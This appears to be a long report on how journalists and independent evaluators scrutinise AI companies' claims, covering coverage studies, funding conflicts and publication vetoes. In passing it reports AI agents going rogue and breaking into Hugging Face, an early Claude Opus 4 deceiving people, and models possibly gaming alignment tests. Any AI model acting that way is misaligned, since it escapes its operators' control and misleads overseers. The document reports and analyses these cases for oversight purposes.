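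Human coders reached a similar conclusion about earlier coverage. For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three graduate students coded 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. The coverage was generally cautious and concentrated on current uses of AI. It was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or vendors. Quoting an outsider may make a story more critical, but a reporter who is already writing a favourable story may also see less need to quote one.

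Danish coverage of AI in companies was more favourable in 2025. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports that 47% of 498 hand-coded articles were positive and 32% were neutral. Business stories may be more favourable than AI coverage in general, because they often describe a company's own plans.

Studies of what reporters cover and whom they quote give more cause for concern. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* describes a 2018 study of eight months of coverage in six British outlets, in which nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* reports that 67% of the people quoted in the New York Times articles it covers, from January to March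 2024, worked in the commercial technology industry. That is one newspaper over three months, so it may not be typical.

These studies measure tone and sources, not whether the capability claims in the articles were true. A negative story can still accept a company's claim without question. For example, a reporter who warns that a new model will put accountants out of work is being critical, but has assumed that the model can do an accountant's job.

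### Two opposed criticisms

In *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, the technology journalist Karl Bode (2026) argues that reporters are too willing to repeat executives' claims without context, correction or challenge. One of his examples is a TechRadar headline announcing Sam Altman's prediction that "Artificial Superintelligence (AGI)" would arrive this year. The headline confuses AGI with superintelligence, which usually means an ability far beyond that of humans. Another is a Fortune story about Elon Musk's predictions, which included robot surgeons within three years.

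Bode chose his examples to make his point, so they show that such stories exist but not how common they are. He names Fortune as one of the worst offenders, yet Fortune later published Forlini's report on the changing figures in OpenAI's launch post. He also calls one executive's forecast about AI-made video games false, which nobody can know until the forecast period ends. A reporter could call it unsupported before then.

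Shakeel Hashim makes nearly the opposite complaint. In *The media reckons with AGI* (December 2024), he wrote that most journalists dismissed artificial general intelligence as a marketing stunt, although people inside the companies were sincerely trying to build it. He compared this with the decades in which newsrooms failed to take climate scientists' warnings seriously, and asked for more reporters on the subject and closer scrutiny of governments. Hashim works for Tarbell, which funds AI journalism, so his employer would benefit from the expansion he recommends.

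Events have mostly supported Hashim's view of the technology itself. Less than two years later, AI systems were proving major mathematical theorems, and a newsroom that had dismissed the subject would have been badly prepared to cover these results. Too much doubt can also cause errors, as when Faisal wrote that nobody had run the formal proof of the Poincaré result.

The climate comparison is weaker. Climate scientists could point to measured warming and broad agreement about its cause, while AI researchers still disagree about how to define general intelligence. Hashim reported that many people at AI companies expected general intelligence within two years. That period ends this month, and without an agreed test nobody can settle whether they were right.

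In Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025), the critic Max Read disputed complaints like Hashim's. He didn't think journalists had been underestimating AI, and noted that the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest American papers were not sceptics. Neither he nor Hashim counted articles. The New York Times figures suggest that its readers heard plenty from the industry, though a paper can quote people without examining their claims.

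### The extinction warnings of September 2026

The coverage of AI risk in September 2026 is a good test of both criticisms. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within about ten years above 10%. Television programmes competed to interview Coxon. Fox News' media column *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) argued that the volume of coverage had added to the sense of crisis, and that the journalists covering it had little idea how serious the threat was.

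Critics in several countries thought reporters had asked too few questions. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for a British campaign against AI companies, Jones (2026) complained that journalists repeated round percentages and seldom asked for evidence. He called the warnings "criti-hype", self-criticism that advertises how powerful a product is. In *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, Prévost (2026) called the coverage a journalistic failure that delighted the industry. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) wrote that Coxon and others had provided "zero evidence" and that the press had helped companies overstate what their software can do.

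These critics were right that a percentage from an expert isn't a measurement. Hubinger gave a personal estimate that no reporter could test. But some of the critics misdescribed the warnings or the evidence. Bode wrote that the press had told people that software had gained human-level awareness. The statements Fox News quoted from Coxon were about hacking, persuasion, bioweapons and the difficulty of controlling AI, none of which requires a machine to be conscious.

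Jones wrote that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That claim was too strong even in October, because METR had already judged that Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI research. METR's finding suggests that AI can speed up AI research, but it does not suggest that the process can run without people or would end in extinction.

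Reporters could have done better by separating three kinds of statement. The first was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, an event supported by records and a company admission. The second, Coxon's remark about what AI developers believe, was a claim about opinions, which a reporter could check by asking more developers. The third, Hubinger's figure, was a forecast. Many people who heard all three in one interview may have taken the break-in as confirmation of the forecast.

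METR's risk report from May would also have given reporters something more specific to ask about than a percentage. Coxon told Fox that there was "hard proof that we don't know how to control" very intelligent AI systems. The break-in did prove that one developer had lost control of some agents. But METR had found that, with a determined effort, companies could still shut down rogue agents, and had warned that this might soon change.

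Hashim's complaint that the press ignores the subject clearly didn't apply that month. The attention had causes beyond one dramatic post. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributed it partly to the Hugging Face incident and the Navier–Stokes result, which had already persuaded more people that AI mattered, and partly to the fact that "fear sells". But Hashim had asked for scrutiny as well as attention. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, a column in The Irish Times, judged that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

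Some critics object to the vocabulary. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026) reports that the Associated Press warned journalists in September against describing AI as if it thinks or wants things. The AP advised them to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. This advice is useful whatever one believes about machine minds, because "the agent went rogue" leaves out what the agent did and who was running it. Reporters aren't the only ones who use the word "rogue", since METR and Transluce use it in their own titles and findings.

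### When a company announces general intelligence

Nieman Lab's *A tech company will claim to have achieved AGI* predicted that an executive would soon stand in front of a screen of benchmark scores and announce that their company had achieved general intelligence, and that the news media would not be ready. It recommended that reporters examine the benchmarks and explain them to readers.

OpenAI came close to this in September 2026, when Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at a launch that featured a 99.9% score on a test with AGI in its name. The Next Web's error and later correction showed that the press was partly ready. Reporters could put Brockman's remark in context just by reading ARC Prize's post about the score.

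Nieman Lab also advised journalists to remember that "reasoning" models do not really reason and are good at matching patterns. This advice is less useful, because the models have since produced valid proofs of new theorems, and a reporter who relied on that description would have underestimated them. It is safer to ask which definition the company is using and what evidence it has for each part. No set of puzzle games could show that a model meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, for example, because that definition is about economically valuable work.

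*AGI is not a milestone* (2025), published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, supports giving such an announcement even less weight. It argues that general intelligence does not mark a sudden change in what AI systems can do or in their effects, so a company's declaration of AGI gives nobody a reason to act. An editor who accepts this could report the declaration briefly and give the rest of the space to what the new model can do that the last one could not.

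### Google's Gemini video

Reporters can sometimes expose an exaggerated claim using the company's own material. Google introduced its Gemini models on 6 December 2023 with a six-minute video in which a person draws, moves objects and makes hand gestures while talking to the AI. The AI appears to watch and answer aloud in real time. When the person silently makes the gestures for rock, paper, scissors, the AI names the game.

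The next day Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg, reported that Google had admitted the conversation had not happened as the video showed it. Google had given the model still images from the footage along with written prompts. According to a Google blog post about the making of the video, the model in the rock, paper, scissors scene had received pictures of all three gestures together and a written hint that this was a game. The notes under the video disclosed only that Google had cut the delays and shortened the answers.

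Google replied that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video illustrated what developers could build. The model could recognise the game from pictures, but viewers had reason to think that it could already follow live video and talk about it, which the recording did not demonstrate. The video was misleading about what the model did in 2023, although what it showed was possible, since Google released a live camera feature for its Gemini app in 2025.

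Olson found this out without access to the model, by asking Google how it had made the video. Google had to answer or be seen to refuse. OpenAI's footnote about its edited Astra clips already covers part of that question, but a reporter would still want to know how many attempts each clip took.

### What reporters do better than evaluators

A reporter can start with a document or a person, whereas an evaluator usually starts with a model. Columbia Journalism Review's *How to report better on artificial intelligence*, a guide by Sayash Kapoor, Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen, describes several investigations that began with documents or people. In one of them, Lighthouse Reports and Wired examined the model and training data that Rotterdam had used to look for welfare fraud. They found that the model often discriminated against women and people who did not speak Dutch, and did little better than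 random guessing. Public bodies often have to release records on request, but private AI developers mostly do not, so reporters who cover them depend more on leaks.

Sources leak only to reporters they trust to protect them. An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement cannot publish an employee's private warning, but a reporter can publish it and withhold the employee's name. Readers must then trust the reporter's judgement of the source, who may have a grievance or know only part of the story. Documents or a second source with independent knowledge make such a report much stronger.

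Reporters can also follow a claim for years. Epic, an American health software company, released a tool in 2016 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it without independent validation. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan found that it performed much worse than Epic had advertised. Stat News then kept attention on the finding with a series of investigations, and a year later Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all version.

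Journalists can also check forecasts by waiting to see whether they come true. Jones recalls that Bill Gates promised in 2004 to end spam within two years, and that Musk predicted fifteen years ago that a person would walk on Mars within ten. A newsroom with an archive can publish such records beside an executive's next prediction. It should also keep sceptics' forecasts, because without them the archive will make every prediction of progress look foolish, including the ones that came true.

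Finally, reporters can cover company behavior that no test of a model would reveal. Time reported in 2023 that OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers about $2 an hour to label offensive material used in training ChatGPT. Forlini found the altered launch figures, and Howlett reported the dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes proof.

In *Covering AI*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, host Kevin Frazier talks with Drew (2026) of The Information and Jared Perlo of NBC News about the barriers reporters face. Both guests are known for scoops about the leading AI companies. Lawfare credits their work with helping lawmakers and regulators keep track of the field, but a public institution that relies on scoops learns mainly what somebody was willing to reveal.

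### Questions that require no testing

Suppose a company announces that its model completes 90% of a set of legal tasks, more than human lawyers do. A reporter with an hour before deadline can still ask four questions.

- *Who measured it?* If the company did, the story should call the score self-reported and name any outsider who has repeated the test.
- *On which version?* The reporter needs to know whether customers can buy the same model with the same settings, and at what price.
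- *How many attempts did the model get?* If the company counted a task as done when any of eight attempts succeeded, a model that succeeds only a quarter of the time would still score about 90%, because the chance that eight independent attempts all fail is 0.75⁸, or 10%. A lawyer who has to find the one good answer among eight would have a very different view of the product.
- *Compared with what?* The lawyers may have had ten minutes per task and no reference books. An older model in the same chart may have run in a different scaffold.

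Kapoor, Schellmann and Sen also advise reporters to ask whether a figure such as "95 percent accuracy" comes from realistic cases, and whether a false alarm or a missed case does more harm. These questions matter most when the tool looks for something rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 social media posts come from students in danger. A tool that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate. A tool that classified 95% of both dangerous and harmless posts correctly would catch 9 or 10 of the dangerous ones but also flag about 500 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 54 would be correct.

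They also advise calling someone who knows the work the tool is supposed to do. When The Dallas Morning News investigated Social Sentinel, a service that claimed to spot students at risk from their posts, experts told its reporters that nobody can reliably predict suicidal thoughts from a single post. For the legal model, the reporter could call a practising lawyer with no stake in the company, read out one of the answers counted in the 90%, and ask whether a client could use it.

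## Who pays the checkers, and who controls what they publish?

Reporters can usually find a lawyer with no stake in an AI company, but finding an AI evaluator without one is much harder. Testing the strongest models requires expensive staff and computing, and many of the people willing to pay for it work for developers or own shares in them. Readers who know who funds an evaluator can see which findings would have put that funding at risk, though not whether a finding is right.

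### When the developer pays

An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason not to upset the client. Economists have measured this pressure outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. Auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013, some factories instead got a randomly chosen auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and their factories polluted less.

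The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of how the auditors were paid. Chimney smoke is also easier to remeasure than the risk from an AI model. Still, few studies test so directly whether auditors become more honest when the company they check no longer picks and pays them.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. It commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch of o3 in December 2024. Epoch then added an acknowledgement to its paper, but the arrangement became widely known only in January 2025, after a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many contributors had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should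 have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

OpenAI had therefore announced o3's 25% on a test to which it held most of the answers. There is no evidence that it trained on them, but outsiders could not verify its verbal promise. Epoch's remedy was a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model that had learned the other answers should do worse on these. The comparison can catch only large effects, though, because a model expected to score about 25% on both sets could, by chance, show a gap of up to about 13 percentage points between 50 held-out problems and 250 others.

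Epoch AI now names its clients in *Support us*, which lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025, a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024, and work for the British government and the investment firm Sequoia. Readers can use the list to check for favouritism. When Epoch checked published GPQA Diamond scores, the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored on average 1.1 points below their developers' figures. The models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which aren't among the listed clients, fell short by almost the same amount. Seven models are too few to rule out a small bias, but these scores show no sign of one.

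### Anthropic and Accenture

The largest sums so far are in a deal between Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside. According to the announcement, each company "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over five years in building capacity for this work. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) called the money a commitment, which is stronger than Anthropic's wording. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading.

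A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose that, but it has more to lose from the rest of the relationship. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies would form a joint business group and train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. They also agreed to invest in a centre inside Accenture for designing products with Claude. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If Faculty's evaluators find a serious fault in Claude, they will be criticising a product that their colleagues recommend to clients.

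Accenture also has a reason to be strict, since its clients would blame it for vouching for a model that then failed them. But the arrangement clearly does not meet the AI Evaluator Forum's request, in an open letter published the same day, that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer.

Stanciuc reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, though the company says that pooled or government money would be better and that neither source exists yet. That is a fair reason to start with direct funding, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose a business partner, because it could have paid a firm it had no other dealings with.

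A developer can also put pressure on an evaluator by being a possible buyer. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that Goodfire, one of the four groups OpenAI invited in November, turned down an OpenAI offer to buy it for more than $5 billion. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Turning down the offer suggests Goodfire values its independence, but its owners know that a friendly relationship with OpenAI might be worth a lot of money.

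### Donations from developers' employees

Transluce has never carried out a paid evaluation, but a large part of its income comes from employees of the companies it studies. According to Transluce, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. These donations were unrestricted, so the donors could not tie them to a project. Transluce received no money directly from the companies.

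An employee who donates may own shares that would lose value after a damaging report, and can stop giving at any time. But some people at AI companies give to evaluators because they want their employers to face more scrutiny. The donations could also bias an evaluator against a donor's competitors. Anthropic employees gave Transluce more than five times as much as OpenAI employees did, and Transluce's best-known investigation in 2026 was about OpenAI's agents. Readers don't have to trust Transluce's motives in that case, because the evidence came from public records and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement in the Australian incidents.

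Transluce has published rules for handling these conflicts:

- It refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits.
- It excludes from an evaluation anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependent.
- It owns no shares in AI developers.
- With its results, it discloses funding from the developer, from the developer's immediate competitors, and from employees of either.
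- If it ever accepts payment for an evaluation, it will say so and require the developer to do the same.

The rule about competitors is unusually useful, because a reader of a report on OpenAI would otherwise have no reason to ask about Anthropic's staff. But the policy sets no upper limit on donations from employees and doesn't define a "significant" interest. It also counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave, so a donation from someone who left Anthropic last month with a large holding of its shares would not count toward the 32%.

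METR has a stricter rule and cannot accept donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such gifts if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. The stricter rule is easier for readers to understand, but it excludes some of the richest and best-informed donors in the field. A younger organisation might not be able to afford to turn them away.

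METR also accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though it discloses that it accepts model access and free tokens. Free use of a model matters to an evaluator whose tests run for days, and a developer can withdraw it without breaking any promise about editorial independence. METR labels its past evaluations to show whether the company took part. The ones marked as having no company involvement are of DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so METR could test them without asking the developers for access.

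### Foundations, shared funds and governments

Philanthropy replaces the developer's money with money from funders who have views of their own. METR says in *Why donate?* that independent funding lets it pursue the research directions it finds most promising. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which gathers money from many wealthy donors. Many people who fund AI evaluation do so because they fear a catastrophe, so an evaluator might worry that reassuring results would lose it support. METR has published such results anyway, for example when it agreed in its review of Anthropic's July risk report that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low.

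Foundation leaders can also have personal ties to developers. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. Nothing suggests that this influenced METR's findings, but the field is small and such connections are common. An evaluator can reduce the risk of influence by having several large funders, so that it can survive losing any one of them, and by publishing their names.

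Developers can also pay into a shared fund that somebody else distributes. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. That is about a hundredth of what Anthropic alone expects to spend on its work with Accenture. With a shared fund, which was part of the remedy in Gujarat, no evaluator depends for money on the company it is checking. But the companies can still jointly cut their contributions if they dislike the results. A compulsory levy would prevent that, and Britain's financial regulator is already funded this way, by fees that banks and other firms have to pay.

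Government-funded evaluators face the least commercial pressure but the most political pressure. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. Ministers who want investment and better services from a company may not welcome a harsh report on its models. Legal independence, a budget fixed for several years and a duty to publish would protect an institute's staff. Even then, the institute might have to keep some findings about weapons or hacking secret.

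### Vetoes, redactions and delays

An evaluator with ideal funding can still have a contract that stops it from publishing. Reports about these contracts often fail to distinguish three powers with very different effects. A *veto* lets the developer block a report, a *redaction right* lets it remove passages, and a *delay* lets it postpone publication. A delay does little harm if it is short and has a fixed end.

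In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In the following weeks both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. A third person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that the information developers most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

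Both companies disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that firms new to this work must submit their reports for its approval until they understand its models better. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

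Anthropic's right to approve a new firm's reports is in practice a veto. If Anthropic needs to correct a newcomer's mistakes, it could send comments and let the firm decide what to change. If the rule covers Accenture, Anthropic will both pay an evaluator and approve what it publishes.

Both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, the sources said, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Reuters published its story on 13 October. Two days later Anthropic announced its terms with METR, which give the company no veto and limit redactions to categories set in advance. The talks had evidently begun to shift before the story came out, so publicity cannot have caused the whole change. Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, under which companies already let evaluators publish confidential details without consent. If that is accurate,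 the contract is more generous than the terms Anthropic and OpenAI have announced.

OpenAI's terms came in November and differ between evaluators. Apollo Research must consider requests to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but OpenAI may not request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. That limit helps protect Apollo's findings, though it is hard to enforce when a passage is both confidential and embarrassing. Transluce must leave out all results about internal-only models.

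Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no log of it, Apollo cannot publish what the engineer said. It can only tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against honest mistakes by employees, but it also weakens one of the main advantages of working inside the company, which is being able to talk to its staff.

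Delays have the best justification, because publishing an unrepaired weakness can help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for assessors call for time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers have long had a workable compromise. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw and then publishes whether or not the repair is ready. If a delay lasted until the developer was satisfied, the developer could block publication indefinitely.

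Reuters also reported measures that could affect findings without changing the text of a report. One was to have company staff observe the evaluators, which would make employees less likely to speak freely. Another was to bar evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would also make companies harder to compare and leave evaluators more dependent on one company. The bar does not seem to have been applied to whole organisations, since METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI by November, though OpenAI did include "cool off periods" in its conflict-of-interest rules.

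### What ties do newsrooms have?

Many publishers now receive money from AI companies, though no developer has a contractual right to edit a newspaper. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, agreed in May 2024 to license its journalism to OpenAI. The Journal reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year, or half a percent of News Corp's revenue at the time. In 2025 The New York Times licensed its work to Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year, about 1% of the Times's revenue.

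These shares are far smaller than the 38% of Transluce's revenue that came from developers' employees. Publishers have somewhat more at stake than the shares suggest, because selling existing articles costs little and most of the money is profit. The contracts also come up for renewal, and a small publisher may depend on one far more than News Corp does.

Other publishers are suing. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023 and spent $10.8 million on such litigation in 2024. A lawsuit like this could push a paper's coverage in either direction. It might lead the paper to play down what AI can do, but the Times also argues that chatbots copy its work and compete with it, and a more capable chatbot is a more dangerous competitor. In the three months after it sued, the Times still drew on the industry for most of the people quoted in the articles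 that Tech Policy Press examined.

Grants also connect some newsrooms to funders with an interest in AI. OpenAI has paid for Axios to open local newsrooms in four American cities. Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, gets part of its funding from a foundation whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic, and Vox discloses this in relevant articles. Tarbell, which places reporters in newsrooms, has received money from philanthropies that worry about the dangers of advanced AI. Funders rarely dictate what an article concludes, but their grants can influence which subjects get a full-time reporter. A newsroom with a fellow paid to cover AI risk will probably run more stories about it.

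Access may matter more to an individual reporter than any of this money, because the reporter benefits from it directly. Karen Hao says OpenAI would not speak to her for three years after she published a critical profile of the company in MIT Technology Review in 2020. She kept reporting on OpenAI and later wrote a critical book about it. A reporter with less standing, or an editor who needs an interview for launch day, might be more careful. Developers can have this effect without threatening anyone, because they choose whom to brief early.

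### Do these ties change coverage?

There is good evidence that advertising can influence coverage. Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz found in 2006 that American personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend investment funds from companies that advertised with them. They found no such link at The New York Times or The Wall Street Journal. A later study by Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante, Brian Knight and Ananya Sen found that American newspapers gave less coverage to safety recalls by car makers that bought more advertising from them.

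No comparable study of AI licensing deals, lawsuits or grants seems to exist. When The Atlantic signed with OpenAI in 2024, it published an article by one of its own editors under the headline "A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI". The Wall Street Journal's account of the vending machine embarrassed Anthropic, but the Journal's owner has a contract with Anthropic's rival, so a suspicious reader could explain either a harsh story or a kind one. These examples show that a deal doesn't guarantee friendly coverage, but not whether it makes unfriendly coverage rarer.

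The existing studies of AI coverage don't settle the question either. Vicsek and colleagues coded articles published before the first big licensing deals. Piper and Pearman's collection runs until September 2024, after several large publishers had signed, but they compared regions of the world, not publishers with and without a contract. A researcher could use a similar collection to compare how coverage changed at outlets after they signed with how it changed over the same period at outlets that never did. The researcher would have to examine which stories the outlets left out as well as the tone of those they ran, because the car recall study found that money influenced what newspapers left out.

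## What follows when an outside check finds a problem?

An independent evaluator can rarely force a developer to act on a finding. The developer may fix the problem, dispute the finding or ignore it, and outsiders often cannot tell which happened.

### How often developers respond in public

For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, 18 November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports date from March 2023 to August 2026 and contain 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, the most advanced models of their time.

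The researchers called a finding adverse if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Of all the findings, 211 (19%) were adverse, and 179 of those met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. The researchers had set these criteria in advance, which made it harder for them to pick cases that suited an argument.

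They then looked for the company's response to each of the 179 findings. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to describe it publicly and explicitly credit the finding. Only 25 findings had such a response, and the other 154 (86%) did not.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a certain prompt gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The finding counts as having a response if the developer blocks the prompt and writes in its next system card that it did so because of the report. It counts among the 154 without one if the developer blocks the prompt but tells nobody, or merely promises to take safety seriously.

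The 86% (154 of 179) is therefore the share of findings without a visible response, and the share that companies ignored must be smaller. Companies have reasons to stay quiet about fixes, since describing a new safeguard can help people get around it. Even if they had silently fixed half of the 154 problems, 77 findings, or 43% of the total, would still have led to no action. Some companies also had little time to respond, because the latest reports came out only about three months before the study.

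The study may also miss problems that evaluators report privately before a launch. In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, because it deceived people so readily. Anthropic wrote that it had since dealt with the underlying fault. Outsiders know about this only because Anthropic published Apollo's advice in the system card.

A second test can show that a company has fixed a problem without announcing it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women in photographs. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji later tested new versions, the error rates for these women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points at all three companies. Amazon's program, which the first audit had not covered, misjudged 31% of them. The three companies might have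 improved anyway, but the contrast with Amazon suggests that being named publicly helped.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access for a new assessment. An evaluator that found a fault in a pre-release model may therefore never learn whether the fault is still there.

Casper and his colleagues found documented uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding government action in only one case. Binding action was rare partly because officials had few powers to use. California's law on frontier models, the first of its kind in an American state, took effect only in January 2026. By contrast, *Outsider Oversight* lists successful lawsuits, congressional hearings and recalls that followed outside audits of older algorithms.

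### How relying on checkers can backfire

A company can present a narrow test as general approval. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, announced that an outside audit had found its assessments to "work as advertised" on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and pointed out that it had covered only one use of the software, a standard assessment for people early in their careers. The auditor had disclosed that limit, but HireVue's announcement gave a much broader impression.

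The same could easily happen with a safety review. In July, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but it also thought the models might have crossed the company's warning threshold for AI research. A company that quoted only the first judgement would mislead its readers, even though the quotation was accurate. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, warned of "checkbox exercises" that people can point to without having found any real risks.

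Several evaluators can also make the same mistake. If three evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a fault, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or about 3%. If they all use the same method and it fails for all of them together, the chance is still 30%. Evaluators of AI models do share methods, such as reading a model's reasoning for signs of deception. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes another possible shared weakness, which is the difficulty of telling whether companies' training simply taught models to game alignment tests. Inviting more evaluators into a company is a good protection only if they work in different ways.

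Readers can mistake one finding for several when many outlets repeat it. On 7 July 2026, the American radio programme Here & Now released *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), an 83-word item about a single outside review, which had found that leading AI companies were backing away from some safety protocols. Public radio stations in the United States routinely share items, and stations in Iowa, Arkansas, Delaware and Tennessee posted this one on their websites under the same headline. Someone who searched for the headline and counted each result as a separate finding would have thought the evidence was four times as strong as it was. A reporter can avoid this mistake by tracing each story back to the people who did the test.

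Finally, politicians and companies can cite the existence of checkers as a reason not to regulate. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic at the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies. A drug maker has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, but if society relies on evaluators, an AI company may sell its model until somebody shows that it is dangerous. The objection is serious because tests that don't find an ability can never fully prove that it is absent, so whoever carries the burden of proof will often lose.

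But the critic's conclusion that evaluations are harmful does not follow. A government that wanted companies to prove their models safe would still need people who could examine the proof, and Illinois could hardly have required audits if nobody knew how to test a model.

### Enron and the auditors

Financial auditing is the usual model for checking AI companies, and it has failed badly at least once. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company, for years. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing both if it upset Enron. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by $586 million since 1997. It went bankrupt within a month, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

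Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. The law made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, so the managers who prepare the accounts no longer choose who checks them. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them.

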